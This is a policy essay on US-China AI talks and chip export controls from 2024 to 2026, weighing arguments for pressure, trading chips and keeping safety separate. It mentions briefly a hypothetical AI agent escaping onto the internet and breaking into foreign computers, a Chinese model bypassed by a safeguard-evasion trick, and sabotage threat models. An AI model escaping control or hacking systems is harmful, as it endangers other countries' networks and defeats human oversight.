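The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country may still use AI to detect missiles, sort intelligence or recommend targets, and neither agreed to inspections. Both governments gave up very little by making the commitment, because neither had any known wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. A suspicious government can accept such a promise more easily than one that requires a real concession.

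The US tightened its controls both before and after the summit. Days before the summit, Washington reportedly ordered the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Sixteen days after it, BIS announced its package of controls on memory and chipmaking tools. Beijing retaliated with its ban on mineral exports but did not withdraw the nuclear commitment. In 2026, Chinese scholars such as Sun Chenghao still treated that commitment as the basis for further work.

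In July 2024, Beijing suspended consultations with Washington on arms control and nuclear proliferation because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. There is no record of it suspending AI talks over a chip rule, which suggests that it ranks the two grievances differently. But the comparison is uneven because there was no regular AI dialogue to suspend after Geneva.

### The year without talks

In 2025 the two governments held no official dialogue on AI. BIS released the diffusion rule in January, a week before Biden left office (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The H20 ban followed in April and the affiliates rule in September.

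Too much else happened at the same time for this to show that tightening stops talks, even though it looks like the best evidence for that claim. A new administration took office with its own staff and little interest in the agenda Biden's officials had built. By April, American tariffs on Chinese goods had passed 100%, and the remaining diplomacy was about trade. Washington might have dropped the AI dialogue that year even if BIS had issued no rules.

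AI talks also did not resume quickly when the controls eased. Washington agreed to H20 sales in July 2025, and the next official agreement on an AI dialogue came ten months later. After the truce in Busan that autumn, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the affiliates rule. In Busan, Xi had named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with fighting money laundering and infectious diseases, but the two governments did not set up AI talks there.

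By the time Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, BIS had opened the H200 to licensing. The two governments agreed to start an AI dialogue, which fits the idea that relaxing the controls helps bring about talks. The Busan truce explains the agreement equally well, because it allowed the presidents to exchange visits, where they could discuss AI among many other subjects.

On 31 May, only weeks after the summit, BIS issued a reminder about Chinese-owned companies abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the reminder clarified an existing requirement rather than adding a new one. The AI dialogue went ahead.

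### A dialogue with two names

In 2026 AI talks moved into the trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the two countries' teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, and describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. A White House technology official had led the US side in Geneva, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was also deeply involved in trade and chip policy, now became the main American spokesman for the dialogue.

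At the end of Xi's visit the two governments published nearly identical texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which China's State Council called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said it was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House promised that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council promised that it would take place in November.

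"Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses the term for all AI because the president dislikes the word "artificial". An executive order has made the term standard in American regulations. The dialogue's American name therefore does not limit it to distant dangers. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text kept "AI" throughout.

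The dialogue's formal purpose is barely more ambitious than that of the Geneva talks. The dialogue adds a channel for either government to tell the other about an AI incident. If an AI agent being tested in one country escaped onto the internet and broke into computers in the other, a prompt warning could keep the affected country from treating the intrusion as a deliberate attack.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to require an alert, or what would happen after one.

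A working telephone line would not by itself make the warnings believable, because a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack would also have reason to call it an accident. A warning becomes more convincing if the sender includes details that are damaging to reveal, such as which model escaped and how its developers lost control of it. The chip controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to withhold such details, because an honest account of an incident might reveal that they had trained the model on smuggled chips, or in a foreign data centre that BIS could then cut off.

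American officials played down the results of the September summit. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", and that Trump said of AI regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is". Chinese officials were more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

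On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a fuller agenda to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up the alert channel. Testing methods are a more practical subject than anything in the Geneva readouts, because engineers could compare them without revealing how the models were built.

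At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to expand their cooperation in trade and technology and manage their differences properly, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Six days later, Washington issued the most important new chip restriction of the year.

### The rule of 16 November

The main provision of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, requires a licence for chips in overseas data centres that rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS will consider applications case by case, a softer standard than the presumption of denial it applied to most Chinese buyers in 2022.

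The requirement also applies after a chip has been installed. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a large share of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If they continue without a licence, they risk losing access to future exports.

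The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned governments that they could face import restrictions or lose their standing in the American licensing system if they tolerate evasion.

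The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips that need a licence unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has reduced the ways they can do so. This affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and look for a manufacturer in a third country.

BIS said its purpose was to undermine the ability of companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. It said such models could help armies and intelligence services develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. This stated reason fits the narrow reading, but the restriction covers Chinese companies training models for hospitals as well as those working for the army. The exemption for online retailers and social media companies covers only recommender systems, the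 software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer.

BIS called the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, since Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the same chips. Morrison Foerster found some of its claims about the past open to dispute, particularly on whether earlier data centres serving Chinese customers had been legal. Companies that relied on the previous understanding now have to worry about past conduct as well as future orders.

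### Why it came out that week

A rule issued as Trump set out for China could easily look like a deliberate message to a reader in Beijing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), encouraged that interpretation by saying the rule "sends a message to the CCP" and would help protect America's lead in the AI race, according to the press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Reuters observed that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meetings with Beijing, so the rule may have been a bargaining move.

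The scandal at Nvidia is at least as good an explanation. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Officials had already been working on the rule for some time. Before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

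The rule's authorship also suggests a dispute in Washington. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Bessent's Treasury helped write the restriction while he was promoting the dialogue with China, so he evidently thought the two were compatible.

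Trump said on 16 November that Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, diplomacy affected the timing of the controls. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account, saying that investigators had been pursuing Megaspeed since 2024.

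### Beijing's answer and the Shenzhen meeting

On 17 November China's foreign and commerce ministries accused Washington of breaking understandings between the two sides. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua. He also accused Washington of interfering in China's normal trade and scientific cooperation with other countries. That description is reasonable, since the rule determines which customers of data centres in Malaysia require an American licence.

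Guo promised only "necessary" steps in reply. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times. That condition allowed the ministry to take no action before the summit.

Neither ministry said which understanding Washington had broken. The public texts from September committed the two governments to a dialogue and a channel, and the governments could keep both commitments while BIS tightened the controls. The ministries may have meant the wider trade truce or something the presidents had said in private. They may also have regarded any new restriction so close to a summit as a breach, even if the texts did not rule it out.

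The reported statements contain no threat to cancel the summit or leave the AI dialogue. Xi had strong reasons beyond the AI talks to go ahead with the summit. He was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen that week, and the truce suspending both countries' newest trade restrictions was due to expire in January.

The presidents met on 19 November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, but said the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed super intelligence and thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

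EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to address its dangers together. Trump could oppose global rules and still want a few guardrails, but he left Chinese negotiators little idea of which ones he would accept.

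On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more decisions than the Lima commitment, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in other respects. The Lima text requires human control, while "involved" could describe an officer who approves a machine's choice of target in a few seconds. Both governments also included the Lima commitment in their accounts of that meeting, but Bessent described the Shenzhen one in a television interview.

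By early December Beijing did not appear to have retaliated against the rule, and it had extended its suspension of the ban on mineral exports to the United States. Neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate November session of the AI dialogue. They may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

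The rule's deadlines leave time to bargain. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, public comments on the rule close on 19 January, and existing data centres have until 17 February to obtain licences. Beijing can therefore wait to see how BIS handles the first applications before deciding whether Washington has "persisted".

### Whether tightening has stopped talks

Beijing is not known to have cancelled an official AI meeting because of a chip rule. It agreed to the first talks while a tightened rule was about to take effect, and it received Trump three days after BIS issued another. China has therefore been willing to talk about AI while the controls were tightening, contrary to the simplest argument against them.

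A weaker claim, that tightening makes talks less likely, is much harder to test. BIS made seven large moves to tighten the controls between October 2022 and November 2026: the first rule, the 2023 revision, the memory and tools package, the diffusion rule, the H20 licence requirement, the affiliates rule and the remote access rule. The six weeks after each of these moves, counting only up to the Shenzhen summit for the last one, make up 255 of the 1,504 days between the first rule and that summit:

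share of days soon after a tightening = 255 ÷ 1,504 ≈ 17%

If the controls had no effect and contacts fell on random days, about one of the six AI contacts should have fallen in those weeks (6 × 0.17 ≈ 1). Two did, the ones in San Francisco and Shenzhen. Two or more would fall there by chance about 27% of the time, so the result is unremarkable. Chance would also reasonably explain finding none, which would happen about 33% of the time. With only six contacts, this comparison was unlikely to detect a harmful effect.

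The choice of six weeks and the list of large moves are both arbitrary. If the list included every addition to the Entity List and every revoked licence, almost any meeting would follow some tightening, and there would be no periods without tightening to compare it with.

Officials also choose when to tighten controls. If they delay a rule when talks look fragile, as Trump suggested Lutnick had done, and issue it when a summit looks safe, talks will continue after every recorded tightening. An observer might then conclude that the controls do no harm, even though officials had avoided tightening when it would have done harm. Trump's habit of applying pressure before summits creates the opposite problem, because it places tightening close to meetings that would have happened anyway.

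### Whether it has thinned their content

Talks can continue but achieve very little, and the export rule appears to have had this effect on the November 2026 summit. On 10 November, before the rule came out, Bessent spoke of exchanging methods for testing models. Afterwards, the presidents agreed on guardrails they did not define.

The rule is a doubtful explanation for the difference, because Bessent's department was writing it at about the time he gave the speech. He probably knew it was coming when he set out that agenda. Trump had also been reluctant to add guardrails in September, when there was no new chip rule. American opposition to regulating AI could have produced the same vague result even without the controls.

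The earlier contacts do not follow changes in the controls either. Biden and Xi reached the nuclear commitment, the most specific result, between two rounds of tightening. The Beijing summit came after the largest relaxation and produced little more than a plan to talk. Before the September summit, the reporter Alina Maria Stan judged that the May talks on AI had produced nothing. The incident channel came eight months after the last relaxation, and by then prominent people in technology and politics were calling for stricter regulation of AI. Fear of accidents may have contributed more to the channel than the H200 licences did.

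The thin content of the talks is clearer from the subjects on the agenda than from the number of agreements. In three years the published results have been promises to talk, a channel, and general statements about human control. None of them requires either government to disclose how much compute it has, limit a training run or admit an inspector. Suspicion caused by the chip controls could explain this, because a country that expects the other to exploit any information has good reason to avoid such subjects. Military secrecy, Trump's dislike of regulation or the short time the two governments have spent on AI could also explain it.

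These two explanations predict different Chinese behavior in private talks. If the controls are the obstacle, Chinese negotiators should tie specific AI proposals to relief on chips, for example by offering to discuss inspections if BIS eases a restriction. If secrecy is the obstacle, they should refuse inspections whatever Washington offers. The readouts cannot show which explanation is right, because governments write them for the public and leave out offers that the other side rejected.

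## Do tighter controls help or hinder an agreement?

The record of official talks is too short to show whether the chip controls have prevented an agreement on AI between the two governments. American strategists therefore argue mostly from assumptions about what would make Beijing accept limits. Nearly all of them want Washington and Beijing to talk about safety, but they disagree about what Washington should do about chip exports in the meantime.

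### The case for pressure

Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recommended narrow talks on safety combined with "maximum pressure", meaning controls tight enough to close every remaining route to American chips. His argument has four steps:

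- Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using AI.
- They will refuse limits on their own AI as long as they think they can catch up, and they think they can close the present gap of eight months.
- Tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months.
- A China that far behind would see an advantage in an agreement that limited American AI even modestly. It would also keep its word, for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

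McGuire rejects two alternatives: loosening the controls in the hope that China will behave well once it has caught up, and waiting for an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis.

The first two steps apply only to agreements that would slow China down. Beijing accepted the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons without first falling further behind, though McGuire thinks the two countries would not both give up any other military use of AI. Chinese scholars have also proposed hotlines, shared testing methods and accident reports, none of which would stop China from catching up. If McGuire is right, Washington needs the extra pressure only for harder agreements, such as limits on training.

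Pressure is also least suited to those agreements. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, draws three conditions for economic leverage from the work of William Norris, a specialist in economic statecraft. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to concede. Controls on the best AI chips may meet the first two conditions, although China's rare earths give it leverage of its own. A demand that China accept a lasting second place in AI would not meet the third.

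Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, makes similar recommendations on different grounds. It argues that closely matched developers release models sooner and test them less, while their governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set the rules and would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

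Anthropic's evidence is mostly about how careful Chinese developers are now. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to want safety talks, but they don't show that American developers would use a longer lead to work on safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with one another, and they would be just as close together if every Chinese company fell two years behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, which would weaken its Chinese competitors.

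Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a weaker claim. According to Domino Theory, a news site, he told CNBC during the summit that the two sides would not be having the same discussions if China were equally far ahead. Even if he is right, the US lead at the time was evidently enough to start talks.

### Whether the gap would widen

The eight-month figure matches an analysis that Axios reported in May 2026, in which the Commerce Department assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. The gap is small after three and a half years of controls, and McGuire blames loopholes.

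A rough calculation shows how much compute the gap represents. The compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, by Ansari's figures. If compute were all that mattered, a developer's lag would be:

months behind = 6 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A lag of 8 months corresponds to a 2.5-fold difference in compute, 18 months to an 8-fold difference, and 24 months to a 16-fold one. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. That 50-fold difference would put China 34 months behind if its developers relied on Chinese chips alone.

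Chinese developers evidently make up most of the difference by using American chips that they have bought, rented or smuggled, and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic wants Washington to stop both, and cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. By the same formula, that would be a lead of about 21 months, close to what McGuire hopes for.

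Chinese developers have also found ways to get more out of limited compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms and model designs, so chips are becoming a weaker chokepoint. Anthropic replies that developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both claims can be true, but only Anthropic's implies that the US-China gap will grow by itself.

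In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a podcast debate with Mallaby, McGuire acknowledged that Chinese developers gain more from distillation as American models improve. A larger American lead would give them better models to copy. McGuire still expects the controls to become more effective each year, because Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's and, according to Huawei's own plans, will be 17 times worse in two years.

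The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is a partial test of McGuire's view. It restricts one of the loopholes he complained about, so if he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027.

### A bargain in numbers

Even if the gap widened, an agreement would not necessarily follow. In this example, all the figures are invented.

Suppose the first country to build a decisive AI gains 100 and the other gains nothing. In an unrestrained race, each side expects to lose 8 to accidents, and an agreement on limits cuts that loss to 2. In return for accepting limits, China receives a share of the 100 in the form of chips, market access or a say in the rules.

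With a gap of eight months, China has a 30% chance of finishing first. Racing is worth 30 − 8 = 22 to China, so China will accept a share of 24 or more, because 24 − 2 = 22. Racing is worth 70 − 8 = 62 to the United States, so the United States will concede up to 36, because 100 − 36 − 2 = 62. Any share between 24 and 36 makes both sides better off. With a gap of 24 months, China's chance falls to 10% and the acceptable range moves down.

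| Situation | Least China would accept | Most the United States would concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 8 months | 24 | 36 | Agreement possible |
| Gap of 24 months | 4 | 16 | Agreement possible on terms worse for China |
| Gap of 24 months, but Beijing still puts its chance at 30% | 24 | 16 | China races |
| Gap of 24 months, and Beijing gives American promises a one-in-five chance of being kept | 20 | 16 | China races |
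| Gap of 24 months; the United States can cut its accident costs to 2 without an agreement, and inspections would cost it 7 in exposed secrets | 4 | 3 | The United States loses interest |

In the first two rows, the wider gap changes which terms both sides would accept but does not make an agreement more likely. For example, if Washington would offer China a share of only 10, China would refuse with an eight-month gap and accept with a 24-month gap, as McGuire predicts. But a share of 30, which both sides would accept at eight months, would be too high for the United States at 24.

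For tighter controls to help, Beijing also has to believe that the gap will last. McGuire says that China will not bargain seriously while it thinks it can catch up. Chinese leaders could keep thinking so for years after American analysts have concluded otherwise, and each successful Chinese model would strengthen their belief.

The fourth row shows a form of the assurance dilemma. When China is far behind, it needs little from an agreement, so it can tolerate more doubt about American promises. With a 24-month gap, the agreement fails only if Beijing thinks the chance that Washington will keep its word is below 25%. With an eight-month gap, that threshold rises to 67% because China is giving up more. This favours McGuire's position, but a longer lead would also make it easier for Washington to break its word, and years of maximum pressure would probably lower Beijing's estimate of the chance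 that Washington will keep it.

Anthropic's own argument leads to the last row. If a long lead lets American developers be careful without an agreement, Washington has less reason to accept inspectors or limits. Donald Trump already opposes global regulation of AI when the American lead is a matter of months, and a two-year lead seems unlikely to make him more willing to accept it.

The example leaves out sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state might attack a rival's data centres, with computer viruses or even missiles, if it saw that the rival was about to gain a monopoly on power through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter either side from trying to dominate. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling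 China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. If they are right, a widening gap becomes dangerous before it becomes useful, because the weaker side has the most reason to strike while it still can.

### What race models find

Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study the size of a lead. The best-known model is from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team hates to lose.

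Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

The leader therefore chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. Doubling the lead raises safety to 0.8, which supports Anthropic's position. But if the measures that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity to 1, safety would stay at 0.4.

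Chip controls plausibly both raise enmity and increase the leader's advantage, so the model alone is not enough to determine whether they make AI safer. But in the model, if enmity is already at its maximum of 1, new controls cannot raise it, and any increase in the lead makes the winner more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks on average when they know more about one another's capabilities, or even about their own. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found that countries cut corners to win when they learn they are close together, but have less reason to when they learn they are far apart.

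These findings concern information about progress. The two governments could instead exchange information about safety tests, which might have the opposite effect, because a government that knows nothing about a rival's precautions may assume there are none.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding used the Armstrong model to argue against Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, but the passage he quotes is about adding more teams to a race, not the size of the lead. His objection about stakes is stronger. In his research, general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI spreads as slowly, being first by a year or two is worth much less than 100, and neither side loses much by accepting limits.

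### Paying with chips

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China shortly before the May summit that he would consider loosening the controls as a "sweetener" if that secured a pact on AI safety. He said he would not give them up unilaterally. McGuire, by contrast, wants to reduce the concessions needed to reach an agreement.

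Mallaby supported the controls in January 2023, when he expected them to produce a large American lead. He now thinks they hold China back by about six months, so Washington would lose little by trading them away. He also changed his mind about Chinese attitudes during an eight-day book tour. He had about 30 conversations there, and people raised AI safety without being asked. He admits this was not a survey, and his own translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

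Mallaby's proposed pact is aimed at criminals and terrorists more than at either government. The United States and China would both review powerful models before release and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove these models' safeguards, and developers cannot switch the models off after an attack begins. He thinks other countries would have to follow, because none has its own full supply of chips and models.

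McGuire answered in their podcast debate that no government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so China should not need a reward for helping to prevent that. But Chinese companies have spread their models abroad largely by giving the weights away, so a ban on doing so would hurt them more than it would hurt American companies that sell access to closed models. Chips might be fair compensation.

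McGuire also doubts that China would honor an agreement once it had the chips. Washington could reduce that risk by licensing the chips in yearly batches and stopping if a Chinese developer released a forbidden open-weight model. Everyone would see the release because open weights are public.

It is less clear that Beijing still wants chips in return for an agreement. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to China's progress towards self-sufficiency, which has made relief from the controls less urgent. Beijing's rationing of the H200 also suggests that it wants foreign chips less. Chipmaking tools would be a more attractive concession, but Washington could not take them back if the agreement failed.

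### Keeping safety apart from chips

Several specialists reject both McGuire's pressure and Mallaby's trade as ways of getting safety, and want export controls and AI safety handled separately. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without negotiating. They argue that Washington should neither offer China better chips in return for limits on its open models nor use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

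Their precedent is the commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The two leaders negotiated when and how to announce it, they write, but each country would have kept humans in charge whatever the other did. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". He thinks each side will take precautions out of self-interest and can learn from the other how to do it better. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

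Sheehan argues against trading for safety measures because safety takes sustained effort on a problem that keeps changing, and a government that makes the effort only as a favour will do it badly. This argument is persuasive for research and testing, where outsiders can hardly tell whether the work is diligent or only looks it. It is weaker for acts outsiders can observe, such as publishing a model's weights or admitting an inspector, which Washington could obtain through a trade even from a government with no interest in safety.

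Trading concessions for precautions would also give Beijing a reason to hold back precautions it would otherwise have taken, so that it could bargain with them later.

The 2024 Geneva talks are usually cited as evidence for separating export controls from talks on AI. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) says the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. McGuire gives a similar but harsher account. Both accounts are American, and the Chinese delegation also included officials responsible for science and industry. Singer thinks a technical conversation has become easier since then, partly because Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has begun its own tests for extreme risks.

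Separation may be hard to maintain. The new dialogue grew out of trade talks, and Bessent represents the American side in both. More importantly, parallel action covers only precautions that each country would take alone. A developer that would slow down only if its rival did the same needs a promise from the rival, and a government that wants such a promise has to negotiate. Sheehan accepts this limit. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and warns that his approach may not be enough.

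### Whether the damage is already done

Paul Triolo, who criticised the small yard, made a similar criticism of Anthropic's paper. In a post that Domino Theory quotes, he wrote that the paper never explains how deeper safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". He added that Americans who publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes make technical dialogue harder.

The tone of the first reaction in China supports Triolo's view. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese science newspaper, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it urged Washington to slow China down just as the two governments were preparing to talk. But Beijing confirmed the AI dialogue five days after the paper appeared, and talks continued after BIS tightened the rules in November. If Triolo is right, the harm is more likely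 to be that engineers share less with one another than that officials refuse to meet. Singer wants companies such as Anthropic to advise on the talks, and Chinese developers may be reluctant to describe their failures to a company that accuses them of stealing.

Supporters of the controls sometimes answer that the diplomatic damage is already done. They argue that China took offence in October 2022 and will not forget it, so easing the controls now would build little trust and give up the advantage Washington gained from them.

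The argument is probably right about easing controls, since Beijing may see chip sales as a way to keep China dependent. It is less convincing about tightening them. In November 2026 Beijing complained about a broken understanding, which it could not have done in 2022. Each new rule can add to the damage, particularly if it arrives during talks. Relations have also recovered from worse, since American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, and in 2000 Congress voted to give China permanent normal trade relations.

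If Washington has already absorbed most of the harm from its existing controls but new ones would add to it, the least harmful option is to leave the controls roughly where they are. Neither McGuire nor Mallaby recommends that.

### Arms agreements under an embargo

Arms control can evidently coexist with an embargo, since the United States and the Soviet Union reached all their nuclear arms agreements while a Western technology embargo was in force. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, coordinated the embargo from 1949 to 1994. Its members, which included most NATO countries and Japan, agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists covered computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. A related body restricted sales to China.

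It is unclear whether the embargo helped. If McGuire's reasoning applied to nuclear weapons, the best agreements should have come when the American lead was widest.

| Year | Nuclear balance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | American monopoly | Moscow refused the American plan for international control of atomic energy |
| 1963 | Large American lead | A hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests |
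| 1972 | Rough parity | The first limits on long-range missiles and missile defences |
| 1987 | Rough parity | A ban on intermediate-range missiles |

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on communication and testing while the Americans were well ahead, but limited their arsenals only after the Soviets had caught up. Four cases are weak evidence, and many other things changed between 1946 and 1987. Still, the cases fit the worked example better than they fit McGuire's forecast, since a country far ahead gains little from a common ceiling and a country far behind does not want to lock in its disadvantage.

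McGuire puts more weight on fear. He points out that nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and that the hotline and the test ban followed within about nine months. He argues that Chinese leaders have had no such experience. But American and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* also credits alarm over the very large nuclear tests of the 1950s. The crisis probably hastened an agreement that was already under discussion.

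Geopolitechs suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model gave the two governments a milder shock in April 2026, when it proved able to find software flaws that experts had missed. Within weeks AI safety was back on the public agenda. This weakens McGuire's claim that the only alternatives to pressure are trust and catastrophe, because a demonstration of danger was enough to restart talks. It also helps his case in one respect, because the danger came from an American lead. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared Mythos to a Gatling gun facing swords.

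Chinese officials may draw a different lesson from the Cold War. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American opinion column that argues for pressure, describes a meeting in Beijing where the writer recalled how the superpowers came to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A Chinese participant replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The embargo's history is also a reason not to rely on a lasting lead. Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from it in *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

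Lists of banned goods tend to grow. CoCom's members meant to restrict only military technology, but in 1976 a Pentagon study, the Bucy Report, shifted American attention from products to the know-how for making them. The report favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers too, because using them would culturally prepare Soviet citizens better for advanced technology. Longer lists are harder to enforce and tempt suppliers to cheat.

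Controlled goods also get through. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had become much quieter, and investigators traced their propellers to milling machines sold by Toshiba of Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno think the inefficiency of the Soviet economy, which could not make good use of the technology it obtained, was perhaps a more important cause of that lead. Chinese companies, by contrast, absorb foreign technology and improve on it.

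The third lesson is that embargoes divide allies. CoCom's members shared a clear military threat and traded little with the Soviet Union, but they quarrelled over enforcement. America's current partners trade heavily with China and feel less threatened by it.

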